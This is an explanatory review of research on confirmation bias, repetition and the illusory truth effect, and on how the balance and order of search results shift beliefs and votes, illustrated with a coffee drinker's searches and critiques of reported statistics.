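# Confirmation Bias and Repeated Exposure in Information Search: How Choosing Among Viewpoints Shapes Belief

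## How choosing what to read can change what one believes

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, choose or interpret information in a way that favours what one already believes. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1960s, for much of that time with puzzles, interviews and printed articles. People now look for much of their information through search engines, where they decide what to type, which links to open and when to stop. Any of these decisions can skew the evidence they see before they have evaluated any of it.

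The problem is most serious for questions on which people defend more than one answer. A position on such a question is a viewpoint. Adopting a viewpoint means coming to hold it, or to hold it more strongly, and researchers measure adoption as a change in a stated belief or attitude. Whether caffeine is healthy is a convenient example because there are honest articles on both sides and most people can change their minds about it without social consequences.

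### From question to belief in four steps

Suppose someone drinks three cups of coffee a day, thinks the habit probably does some good, and decides to look it up.

Some search queries are directional, meaning that they presuppose an answer. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked 768 people for their beliefs about caffeine and five other topics, then had them write the search term they would use. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis judged that 25% of the caffeine queries leaned towards one answer. Scientific American quotes two of them, "caffeine negative effects" and "benefits of caffeine". Directional queries tended, weakly, to match what the writer already believed. Hardly anyone seems to do this on purpose. In another group, who each picked a food or drink they were unsure about, only 8% said they had worded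 the query to confirm a belief.

The search engine then returns a page of links, ranked largely by how well they match the query. Someone who types "benefits of caffeine" gets pages about benefits. Even with a neutral query, the top links can happen to share a viewpoint, and few people read far down the list.

The coffee drinker then chooses which pages to read. Titles and snippets often show which side a page is on, so a person can look at ten links, open three that support their view, and skip the rest. Psychologists call this selective exposure, or congeniality bias, and it is part of confirmation bias.

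Interpretation comes last. The drinker opens an article on caffeine and insomnia and decides that it is about people who drink far more than three cups. In a well-known experiment that Leung and Urminsky cite, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one with evidence for a deterrent effect and one with evidence against it. They mostly found the study that supported their view sound and the other one flawed.

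Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking*, name three "pressure points" where confirmation bias can enter: formulating the query, selecting content, and resisting information that conflicts with a belief. Their list does not include the results page, which may be lopsided because of the ranking formula or the searcher's own query. Nobody can tell which from the page alone.

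Google now often places an AI summary, a machine-written answer, above the links, and users then choose links less often. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a two-week field experiment with more than 1,000 users, using a browser extension that removed the summaries for some and left them in place for others. They report in ProMarket that a summary cut clicks to outside sites by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without any click by 34.5%. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports, from browsing records, that users followed a result on only 15% of visits to pages without a summary and very rarely opened the sources that a summary cited. In many searches, then, users choose no link, and what they read depends only on their query and what the results page shows.

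Some people have an AI agent do the whole search, and the agent goes through the same steps. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that were given a wrong hypothesis before they searched. Two GPT-5.6 models missed the correcting evidence mainly at retrieval, Qwen3-Next missed it when choosing what to open, and Haiku opened it but still went wrong.

### What people see and what they click

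Exposure is what appears on a person's screen, such as the links on a results page, while engagement is what the person clicks, opens or reads. Confusing the two can lead to a wrong explanation of why someone read only one side. A coffee drinker who reads only favourable pages about coffee may have been shown no others, or may have been shown five others and skipped them.

Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, measured both the search results people saw and the ones they followed. During the 2018 and 2020 US elections, volunteers installed a browser extension that saved each Google results page they saw. The researchers matched those pages with records of which results the volunteers followed and what else they visited. They scored each news site from −1 (only Democrats shared it on Twitter) to 1 (only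 Republicans did), and compared the average strong Republican with the average strong Democrat.

| Gap in average score | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News on the results pages | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results that users followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The gap widens as the user has more choice. Robertson and colleagues conclude that users' own choices drive engagement with partisan news more than Google's ranking does. That seems right, but exposure on a search engine is also partly a choice, because the user wrote the query. The small differences in exposure largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for queries and demographics. The partisanship scores also apply to whole sites, so two people who open opposing opinion columns in the same newspaper receive the same score.

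People can engage with a viewpoint without adopting it. In the experiment reported in *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior*, prior beliefs affected how some participants browsed and clicked, but participants' beliefs changed little during the search.

### How far an article should move a belief

Belief updating means changing how strongly one believes something after receiving evidence. Bayes' rule gives the standard for doing it correctly, and its odds form is the easiest to use:

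odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false.

Suppose the coffee drinker thinks there is a 60% chance that three cups a day do more good than harm. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The drinker then finds a favourable article of a kind that is twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds double to 3 and the probability rises to 75%. Three such articles would raise the odds to 1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12, or a probability of about 92%.

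But suppose the drinker found all three articles by searching for "benefits of caffeine". That query would have brought up favourable articles in either case, so the likelihood ratio for finding them is close to 1, and the drinker should still be near 60%. The findings in the articles may be good evidence, for example if they come from a large trial, but the number of articles is almost no evidence. Multiplying the likelihood ratios also assumes that each article adds something new. Three articles that retell one press release are a single piece of evidence, even if the repetition makes the claim feel familiar.

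Biased interpretation introduces a different error, because the reader assigns the wrong likelihood ratios to articles. Suppose a reader who is 60% confident in a claim reads two favourable articles, each with a fair ratio of 2, and two unfavourable ones, each with a fair ratio of 1/2. If they use these ratios, they stay at 60%. If they count the favourable articles as 2 but treat the unfavourable ones as 1, they end at 86%.

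It can still be reasonable to trust some sources less than others. If a site prints scare stories about coffee regardless of the evidence, its latest one has a likelihood ratio near 1 and should barely change a reader's belief.

### Reading an effect size

Experimenters usually report how much beliefs changed as an effect size. One common effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Hedges' g is d with a slight correction for small samples. It is about 2% lower than d when each group has 20 people, and it is interpreted the same way.

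If two groups rate caffeine from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, roughly what Leung and Urminsky's caffeine experiment implies, a d of 0.3 means that their averages differ by about 0.4 of a point. The two groups' ratings overlap almost entirely. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher group will give a higher rating than a random person from the lower group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Leung and Urminsky found a d of 0.29 when they randomly assigned people to one of two opposite Google queries about future crime rates. The same procedure gave a d of 1.08 for caffeine, which means the person from the higher group would give the higher rating about 78% of the time.

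For one study of food and drink, Leung and Urminsky report an effect size of d = 1.97, but their test statistic (t = 4.51, with 672 degrees of freedom) implies a d of about 0.35. Combined with the averages of 4.30 and 3.62, the test statistic also implies a standard deviation close to 1.97, so they probably reported the standard deviation as d by mistake.

The correlation r describes how closely two measures go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.13 between people's beliefs about caffeine and the lean of their queries. Squaring r shows that belief accounted for less than 2% of the variation in queries. The tendency is real across the 768 people, but a person's belief about caffeine is a poor guide to what they will type.

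### The standard experiment

In many experiments on search and belief, participants state their attitude, use a real or mock results page while software records their clicks, and then state their attitude again.

Cau and Tintarev (2024), in *Navigating the Thin Line*, asked people to rate their attitudes toward atheism, intellectual property rights and school uniforms from −3 to +3, and kept those with a strong attitude on at least one topic. Participants imagined having dinner with a friend who was passionate about that topic, then used a mock search engine to read about it. Whatever they typed, they got the same 40 results, but the study randomly assigned them an order that was either fairly balanced or tilted against their own attitude. Afterwards, they rated their attitude toward the topic again.

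Random assignment is the strength of the design. If two groups start out alike and see different pages, a later difference in their beliefs could come from the pages or from participants guessing what the experimenter hopes to find. Leung and Urminsky tested the second possibility by telling 251 people that they were looking at results for caffeine's benefits, its risks or both, while showing all of them the same page. Beliefs did not differ between the groups.

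Comparing people's attitudes before and after a search gives weaker evidence that the search changed them. In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, Wang and Liu (2024) had 1,321 crowdworkers complete three queries each. On average, attitudes moved 0.76 points towards neutral after the first query and hardly at all after the other two. But the overall shift did not differ significantly between balanced and slanted sessions, and the study included only people who already had an opinion. Some people who give an extreme rating once will give a milder one next time even without searching, which may explain part of the 0.76-point shift.

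Clicks can also be hard to interpret. Of the 257 participants whom Cau and Tintarev analysed, 49 (19%) never opened a result. Because 65% of those 49 had been assigned the tilted page, they suspect a backfire effect, in which people shown opposing material reject it and quit. That may be part of the explanation, but some participants may simply have wanted to finish, since the task paid £1.40 and the median participant spent only about six minutes on it. Wang and Liu required at least three clicks per query, so their data don't have this gap but include clicks that some people would not otherwise have made.

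In *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021) gave Japanese adults five to ten minutes to search the real web, using any search engine, and decide whether Zainichi Koreans, long-term Korean residents of Japan, make up more than 20% of the country's welfare recipients. The true figure is about 1.7%. A control group looked up an unrelated claim about online shopping. In the control group, 38% believed the false claim about welfare, compared with 26% of those who had searched for it. The difference was largest among people who disliked South Korea and so were inclined to believe the claim. Searching can correct a belief as well as entrench it, at least when a single figure can settle the question and people are asked to find the truth. However, only about half of the assigned participants finished the study.

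In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) added a short AI summary to a mock search results page and also included an AI-generated podcast. About 41% of the 483 participants ended with their attitude unchanged, and whether the page or the podcast came first made little difference (d = −0.10).

In these experiments, participants rate their attitudes a few minutes after reading. The experiments don't measure whether the new attitude lasts the week or whether the coffee drinker cuts down. Participants are paid and mostly search once, on a topic the researchers picked, while a person with a real worry may come back to it every evening.

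### Five views of where belief goes wrong

One view is that repetition changes belief. People rate a statement as truer when they have met it before (the illusory truth effect), so searchers become more likely to believe whatever they read most often. Another view is that the balance and order of links on the results page determine what searchers come to believe. Researchers who study selective exposure focus instead on searchers' tendency to choose sources that agree with them. According to the narrow search account, the wording of the query determines the answer before any link appears. Some theorists argue that favouring sources one agrees with can be reasonable, since a person with good grounds for a belief also has some grounds to doubt whoever denies it.

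These views differ on where the one-sidedness arises and whether changing what people see changes what they believe for long. If the one-sidedness comes from the query or the ranking, a broader page of results should help the coffee drinker at once. If it comes from the drinker's own choices, a broader page may only add links that the drinker skips. And if belief follows repetition, one balanced page may be outweighed by everything else the drinker reads that month.

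## Repetition: why a claim met again seems truer

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported the illusory truth effect in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (1977). They gave people 60 plausible claims that few college students would have known to be true or false, and asked how sure they were of each one's truth or falsity. Participants did this three times, two weeks apart. Some claims appeared in every session and others did not. Ratings of the repeated claims rose, while ratings of the others stayed the same.

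The effect of repetition did not depend on whether a statement was true. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) quote a true statement, "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and a false one, "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials" (capybaras are rodents).

In the experiments, a false sentence was as likely to be repeated as a true one. Seeing a sentence again was therefore no evidence that it was true (the likelihood ratio was 1), and it should not have changed a careful reader's belief. Participants still found the repeated sentences more believable.

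*A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021) describes the two phases of most later experiments. Participants first read or hear a set of statements, often while doing a small task such as rating how interesting each one is. Later they rate the truth of a longer list, about half old statements and half new. Careful experimenters also swap the sets between participants, so that a statement is old for one person and new for another. If old statements still get higher ratings on average, the earlier exposure must be the reason.

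### Where the feeling of truth comes from

Most researchers explain the effect by fluency, the felt ease of processing a statement. People read a sentence more easily the second time, but they seldom trace that ease to the earlier reading. They have also learned from experience that easy statements are more often true than hard ones. This is somewhat reasonable, because people usually repeat the correct account more often than any of the incorrect ones. So they take the ease as a hint that the sentence is true, even when it comes only from having seen the sentence on a list.

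If so, anything that makes a sentence easier should make it seem truer. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which people gave higher truth ratings to statements in easy-to-read print or easy-to-understand speech, without any repetition. The effect should also depend on what people have learned about ease. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, cite work in which the effect reversed once participants had come to associate ease with falsehood. The print result doesn't fit easily with a simpler explanation, that people half-remember a claim and assume they got it from somewhere reliable.

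The psychologists Unkelbach and Rom proposed a referential account of where the ease comes from. The words in a statement refer to things in memory, and some of those things are already linked. *That's just like, your opinion, man* (Riesthuis and Woods, 2023) gives the example "The pan-American highway is the longest road in the world". A reader may already connect the highway with roads but not with being the longest in the world. Reading the sentence creates that link. At the next reading the parts fit together better, so the sentence is easier to process and seems truer.

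The referential account puts more weight on meaning. A paraphrase should make a claim seem true about as much as repeating the original sentence does, because it connects the same things in the same way. A sentence that uses the same words to make an inconsistent claim should not benefit. Ye and colleagues found that a paraphrase raised truth ratings at least as much as an exact repetition (g = 0.63 against 0.36), although only 16 effect sizes involved paraphrase and the difference was not statistically significant. This matters for search because web pages on coffee often make the same claims but seldom in the same sentences. The finding does little to decide between the two accounts, because a familiar idea may also be easier to process in new words.

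### How big the effect is, and when it disappears

Ye and colleagues pooled 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies in this field tend to report larger effects than big ones, as would happen if many small studies with weak results went unpublished. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimate the effect of repetition at g = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. By the same conversion as for the caffeine experiments, a repeated statement would be rated truer than a new one about 60% of the time.

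Nobody seriously doubts that the effect exists, but there is some reason to distrust the exact figure. Henderson and colleagues, who made the systematic map, planned a meta-analysis but gave it up because so many papers reported too little to calculate an effect size without strong assumptions. Ye and colleagues had to fill in standard deviations for 136 of their 366 effect sizes and correlations for 282. When they tried low and high values for the missing numbers, the estimate stayed between 0.35 and 0.44, which is reassuring. This check would not help, however, if the studies with complete reports differed from the rest in some other way.

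The average also combines very different results. The variances that Ye and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 0.45 among the true effects, so most would lie between −0.5 and 1.25. Some of the spread comes from what people read and what they were doing when they first read it.

| Condition | g | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
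| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 | 12 |
| Only read or heard at first | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| Judged for truth at first | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| Came with a cue that it was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |
| Came with no cue | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| Same people rated old and new | 0.38 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 361 |
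| Different groups rated old and new | 0.17 | −0.28 to 0.61 | 5 |

Of the items in the table, headlines most resemble a page of search results, and the effect for headlines is less than half the overall average. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because researchers often take headlines from real misinformation rather than choosing ones whose truth is uncertain, and because readers may be warier of anything that looks like a social media post.

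The effect nearly disappears when people judge a statement's truth the first time they encounter it. But participants in the 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues judged truth from the start and still showed the effect. The experiment's two-week delay may explain the difference. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that an early truth judgement protects people mainly when the test follows soon afterwards, and that the protection is gone after about two days.

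Participants who learned that a statement was false when they first encountered it later rated it as less true than a new one. Telling people afterwards which statements had been false, or that everything from a certain speaker was false, also strongly reversed the effect of repetition, though few studies tested this. A general warning that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

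The last row of the table is a weak point in the evidence. In nearly all the experiments, the same person rates old and new claims side by side. An old claim may feel easy only because the one before it felt hard, and Hassan and Barber mixed old and new claims because they expected this contrast to strengthen the effect. Someone who reads only familiar claims has no such contrast, and five effect sizes are far too few to show whether repetition would still make those claims seem truer.

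### More repetitions and longer gaps

Ye and colleagues left out studies in which people saw a statement several times before rating it, so their average applies only to a single earlier exposure. Hassan and Barber tested more repetitions. In their first experiment, 51 people saw trivia statements one, three, five, seven or nine times and rated how interesting they were. A week later, they rated the truth of those statements, mixed with new ones, on a scale from 1 to 6. New statements averaged 3.76, statements seen once 4.27, and statements seen nine times 4.69.

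In the second experiment, 57 people saw statements up to 27 times. New statements had an average truth rating of 3.64, and those seen once, nine, 18 and 27 times averaged 4.26, 4.78, 4.72 and 4.87. The first showing raised the average by 0.62 of a point, and the next 26 together raised it by 0.61.

Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, which would mean that belief keeps rising without limit, but in ever smaller steps. But they compared a logarithmic curve only with a straight line. On the logarithmic scale they used, each doubling should add the same amount to belief. In the second experiment, the first doubling added 0.62, but the increase was only about 0.22 per doubling between one and nine showings, and about 0.06 per doubling between nine and 27. Belief therefore seems to level off, although with 57 people it is hard to be sure. Either way, the tenth article to repeat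 a claim probably raises belief much less than the first.

The increase shrank over a month in *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021). British adults sorted 64 trivia statements by topic, then rated the statements they had sorted and new ones for truth, from 1 to 7, on four occasions. Each statement appeared in only one of the four tests, so an earlier rating could not affect a later rating of the same statement. Among the 567 people in the analysis, the repeated statements scored 0.68 of a point higher than new ones immediately, 0.39 higher after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month.

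About a fifth of the effect therefore remained a month after a single reading. The decline fits the fluency account, since ease should fade with time. It counts against the idea that the effect grows as people forget where they read a claim and start to credit it to a better source. It also raises a problem for a refinement of the fluency account, in which people discount the ease when they can tell that it comes from repetition. They should have been best able to tell this in the first test, minutes after sorting the statements, but the effect was largest then.

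Ye and colleagues compared studies with different delays and found no steady decline. But those studies also differed in their materials and tasks. Henderson and colleagues followed the same people through all four tests, so their result is better evidence of how the effect changes over time.

A worried coffee drinker might meet a claim a few times a week for months, which neither experiment reproduces. Hassan and Barber's participants saw all 27 showings in a session of a little over an hour. Hassan and Barber suspect that spreading the showings out would have a stronger effect, and they mention preliminary results from their laboratory that support this. If so, habitual searching could affect belief more than the hour-long session did.

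### Claims that people already have views about

Few people care whether the capybara is a marsupial, but on a question where people defend different answers, the reader may favor one. The reader may also think that "true" is the wrong word for a claim about what is best.

Riesthuis and Woods ran three experiments with 552 people to test whether repetition makes opinions seem truer. For decades, researchers had cited a 1989 study by Arkes and colleagues as evidence that it does, in about 55 articles by Riesthuis and Woods's count. But the 1989 study did not test opinions separately, and the result behind the claim was not statistically significant.

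In the first two experiments, participants began by classifying each statement as a fact or an opinion. They later rated repeated opinions no truer than new ones. Political opinions, such as "The death penalty is one of the best deterrents for violent crime", averaged 4.18 when repeated and 4.14 when new, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the third experiment, 186 people sorted the same statements by topic instead. Repetition raised their ratings of political opinions by 0.12 of a point, and it did the same for general opinions and true facts. So repetition seems to affect opinions too, but noticing that a statement was an opinion protected people from the effect. Most readers of a results page probably don't sort it into facts and opinions.

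Riesthuis and Woods also report that the effect reversed when they analyzed only the general opinions that a participant had correctly classified as opinions. The repeated ones scored lower than the new ones (3.78 against 3.99 in the first experiment).

However, that comparison is weak evidence. Dropping the opinions that a participant had taken for facts probably removes the most believable ones, and the new statements couldn't be filtered the same way because nobody had classified them.

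Climate change is a harder test, because many people hold firm views on it. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, showed people a mix of claims about weather and climate, and 15 minutes later asked them to rate the truth of old and new claims from 1 to 6. The main analyses covered only people who accept climate science, 47 in the first experiment and 110 in the second. They rated claims that fit climate science as truer than sceptical ones. But seeing a sceptical claim just once before also raised its average rating, from 2.88 to 3.37 in the first experiment and from 3.18 to 3.78 in the second. The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so in the second experiment the average moved from the false side to the true side.

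The 36 participants who were most alarmed about climate change showed the same pattern, with a rise from 2.97 to 3.50. This counts against the view that people simply reject whatever conflicts with their beliefs, especially as participants had answered questions about their own attitudes just before reading the claims. However, the samples were small, and Jiang and colleagues excluded about four in ten respondents, mostly for failing a check against bots or looking up answers. In addition, half of the sceptical claims in the first experiment were true, and a person can accept a true claim that sceptics make without becoming more sceptical about climate change.

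In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) ran a larger experiment with 296 Americans and found a much smaller effect. An earlier study had found that repetition increased the perceived truth of trivia about four times as much as that of conspiracy claims. Bowes and Fazio suspected this was because the conspiracy claims were less plausible, so they paired each one with an equally implausible piece of false trivia. For instance, they paired a claim about mind-control devices in vaccines with the claim that a hurricane is a cyclone over land.

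Repetition raised the average rating of conspiracy claims from 2.83 to 2.91 on a scale from 1 to 6, and that of trivia from 2.80 to 2.95. Bowes and Fazio conclude that the effect is similar for both. That may be right, but the rise for trivia was nearly twice as large, and they calculated that the experiment had only a 41% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The clearer finding is that one extra showing raised belief in a conspiracy claim by less than a tenth of a point, leaving the average well on the false side of the scale.

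### Liking something, and getting tired of it

The mere exposure effect, which the psychologist Robert Zajonc made famous, often comes up alongside the illusory truth effect, but it concerns liking rather than belief. People come to like a neutral, unfamiliar thing more after seeing it repeatedly. Ease of processing may also explain this, but a shape or a melody cannot be true or false, and someone can grow fond of a brand of coffee without believing anything new about it. Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis in which liking rose up to about 62 exposures and then fell.

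Research on persuasion shows that the effect of repeating an argument can reverse much sooner. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found that agreement with a repeated message can rise at first and then fall as people get bored. Another meta-analysis that Hassan and Barber cite found that in advertising, attitudes improve for about ten exposures and then get worse.

In a study described by Hassan and Barber, Koch and Zerback gave people a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The claim that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations appeared in it one, three, five or seven times. Their statistical model suggested that repetition made the claim more believable, but also lowered belief by making readers trust the speaker less and suspect an attempt to persuade them.

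Readers have no reason to suspect a motive behind a list of trivia, but they do when a coffee company's website mentions antioxidants in every paragraph. If they meet the same claim on seven different sites, they might not suspect a motive, because no single writer seems to be pushing the claim, even if all seven sites copied it from one source.

### From a truer sentence to an adopted viewpoint

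These experiments directly measure a person's truth rating of one sentence, usually within minutes and at most a month later. A truth rating is a stated belief, so a higher rating counts as adopting a viewpoint if the viewpoint consists of that one claim. But most viewpoints depend on several claims and on how a person weighs them. The coffee drinker might come to rate "coffee disturbs sleep" half a point higher and still think that three cups a day do more good than harm.

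The larger step, from rating a claim as truer to sharing the view or acting on it, is therefore mostly inferred. Ye and colleagues excluded studies that asked people whether they agreed with a statement or believed it, rather than whether it was true. Riesthuis and Woods asked how truthful an opinion was, and a person may call an opinion truthful without sharing it. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether attitudes to climate change changed. Bowes and Fazio list what remains untested for conspiracy claims, including whether the increase in perceived truth lasts, spreads to other conspiracy theories or changes behaviour.

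Evidence from outside the laboratory cannot isolate the effect of repetition. Hassan and Barber cite a study of two Fox News hosts early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Tucker Carlson warned viewers about the virus from early February 2020, while Sean Hannity played it down until mid-March. Heavier viewing of Hannity relative to Carlson was associated with about a third more cases in mid-March and a third more deaths in early April. Hassan and Barber presume that viewers believed what they had heard repeatedly, but viewers might have believed a host they trusted after hearing the message once.

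Repetition may have a smaller effect in a search than in a list of trivia. People who look something up often want to know whether it is true, and judging a claim's truth at the first meeting cuts the effect to almost nothing for a day or two. They may also know something about the source. But people skim far more titles and snippets than they open, giving each a few seconds and little scrutiny, which is close to the passive reading that produced a g of 0.47. Repetition could therefore make claims seem truer even when the searcher never clicked on them. This is a guess from the laboratory results, since none of these experiments used a results page.

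If the step does hold, repetition should favour whichever side a person has read more. Jiang and colleagues found that it raised belief in claims from both sides by similar amounts, so a reader who meets both equally often should end up roughly where they started. Hassan and Barber's second experiment suggests that even unequal exposure is easier to correct than it sounds. Statements that people had seen nine times scored 1.14 points higher than new ones, but only 0.52 points higher than statements they had seen once. By that measure, if a coffee drinker has read nine times that coffee is good for the heart and never that it disturbs sleep, reading the second claim once would remove more than half of the imbalance.

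The calculation assumes that claims on opposite sides of an issue behave like unrelated trivia. They may not, because a reader who already believes one side can argue against the other side's claims and may judge them false on first reading.

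## The results page: how the balance and order of results move opinion

If people come to believe what they meet often, the results page matters a great deal, because it largely determines what someone using a search engine meets. Searchers can only open links on the page, and they mostly open those near the top. Few notice when the top links share a viewpoint, and many have no firm opinion to guide their choice. When experimenters randomly assign people to see the same articles in opposite orders, the two groups come away with different opinions. Because the assignment is random, what people wanted to find cannot explain the difference. This is the strongest reason to think that the page matters more than the searcher.

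### Position bias

Position bias is the tendency to look at and click on a result because it ranks high, whatever it contains. *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), the psychologist Robert Epstein's written testimony to the US Senate, reprints an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine. The first result drew 32.5% of the clicks and the second 17.6%, while only 8.5% went to results beyond the first page. The last link on the first page drew 2.4 times as many clicks as the next link, the first on the second page.

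Top results are often the most relevant, so frequent clicks on them are only weak evidence that position itself influences people. But in eye-tracking studies that Epstein cites, people focused on the highest results even when more relevant ones were further down.

Epstein thinks search engines train people to do this. Most searches are for simple facts, and the right answer is nearly always at the top, so people learn to trust the top links. They then carry that trust over to questions such as which candidate is better. In one of Epstein's experiments, the researchers put the answers to simple questions in random positions on the page. Slanted political results then had less influence on people, as expected if the trust is a learned habit.

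### Five election experiments

In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested whether position bias could change votes. They coined the term SEME for a shift in opinion caused by results ranked in favour of one viewpoint.

The researchers recruited 102 people in San Diego for each of their first three experiments and asked them about the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, which few of them knew about. Participants read short biographies, rated both candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine, which offered 30 real results on five pages, before answering the same questions again.

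Everyone had the same 30 results. One group saw them ranked from most favourable to Gillard to most favourable to Abbott. A second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. Epstein and Robertson masked the slant in the next two experiments by moving one article for the other candidate up to fourth place in the second experiment and third place in the third. The fourth experiment repeated the third with 2,100 people across the US. The fifth took place during India's 2014 national election, with 2,150 people who had not yet voted and three candidates they knew well.

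| Experiment | Vote manipulation power | Net gain, as a share of people with a slanted page | Showed no awareness of the slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no mask | 48.4% | 22% | 75% |
| San Diego, mask in fourth place | 63.3% | 28% | 85% |
| San Diego, mask in third place | 36.7% | 16% | 100% |
| US, online | 37.1% | 19% | 91.4% |
| India | 10.6% | 4% | 99.5% |

Epstein and Robertson counted people as aware of the bias only if they said that something about the rankings bothered them and then described a bias in their own words. This probably missed some people who noticed the bias but did not mind it. Noticing the bias did not seem to reduce its effect. In the online US experiment, the opinions of the 120 people who noticed it moved at least as far as everyone else's.

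### What the percentages measure

Vote manipulation power (VMP) is the percentage rise in the number of people who choose the candidate that their page favours:

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Here x is the number of people in the slanted groups who chose the favoured candidate before searching, and x′ is the number afterwards. In the first experiment, 8 people in the Gillard group chose Gillard and 23 in the Abbott group chose Abbott, so x was 31. After the search the numbers were 22 and 24, so x′ was 46. Fourteen of the 15 extra votes went to Gillard. The VMP is 15/31, or 48.4%. The second column of the table has a much lower figure because the two groups had 68 people in total.

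Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that the measure adds up the gains from opposite manipulations, although a real search engine could favour only one candidate at a time. Zweig also rejects Epstein and Robertson's formula for estimating the largest winning margin that a slanted engine could control. They multiply the share of voters with internet access by the share of those voters who are undecided, and then by VMP. They describe VMP as the share of undecided voters whom the ranking can sway, and Zweig is right that it isn't. But the formula still works for a margin if undecided voters start evenly split between two candidates. A VMP of 37% then means that 18.5% of them switch sides. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin among undecided voters changes by 37 points.

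The final votes in the online US experiment are easier to interpret than VMP. Before the search, between 45% and 48% of each group chose Gillard. Afterwards, 70% of those shown the Gillard-first order chose her, compared with 54% of the control group and 33% of those shown the Abbott-first order. The control group drifted about 6 points towards Gillard. Relative to that drift, the slanted orders had large effects, moving votes 18 points towards Gillard and 19 points towards Abbott.

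The Indian result is much smaller. By Zweig's count, each of the three slanted orders moved 2% to 4% of all participants to the candidate it favoured, depending on the candidate. The study had no control group, but a general drift towards one politician cannot explain why all three candidates gained.

Epstein and Robertson also report a VMP of 19.8% for India, calculated after removing 56 people who had left the favoured candidate. Their numbers imply that 133 people moved towards the favoured candidate and 56 moved away. They argue that a search engine could identify people who react against the slanted ranking and not show it to them. But people whose preferences waver at random will switch in both directions, so counting only the switches towards the favoured candidate mistakes some random wavering for influence.

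The 80% figure that Epstein has often quoted for "some demographic groups" comes from moderate Republicans in the online US experiment. Zweig points out that anyone who checks enough subgroups will find an extreme one by chance.

Even so, the effect itself is well supported. According to a sceptical commentary in The Daily Beast, all 60 comparisons across the five experiments went in the predicted direction. The comparisons are not independent, since the same people answered several questions, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance.

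### Results on other topics

*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) used the same design with 1,137 Americans and asked whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. The equivalent of VMP was 25.0% for artificial intelligence, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for sexual orientation. On an 11-point scale, people who had seen opposite orders ended up about 1.8 points apart on artificial intelligence and 2.35 points apart on fracking. Given the spread of the ratings, these differences correspond to d values of about 0.6 and 0.8. But the study admitted only people who said they had no strong beliefs about the topic, and it was a replication by the laboratory that discovered the effect.

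In *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), a separate team gave participants up to ten results in either the most or the least slanted order. The slant predicted how opinions moved only when people clicked through to the articles. This suggests that a slanted ranking works mainly through what people go on to read, but people who choose to click may differ from those who don't, which could also help explain the result.

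### Order or balance

A slanted ranking could change opinion because people give an article more weight for ranking first, or because they give every article the same weight but read more of them from one side. The election experiments cannot separate the two explanations, because the first page consisted entirely or almost entirely of articles for one candidate.

In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to isolate the effect of order. They gave 364 people with mild opinions a single page of ten results on a question such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. Five results supported the claim and five opposed it. The order ranged from well mixed to all of one side followed by all of the other. Participants had to spend at least two minutes on the page.

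Attitudes changed by about one point on a seven-point scale, and the size of the change did not differ significantly between the result orders. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 8.6 times as likely if order had no effect as if it had one. Draws and colleagues conclude that order effects are an unlikely explanation for the search engine manipulation effect.

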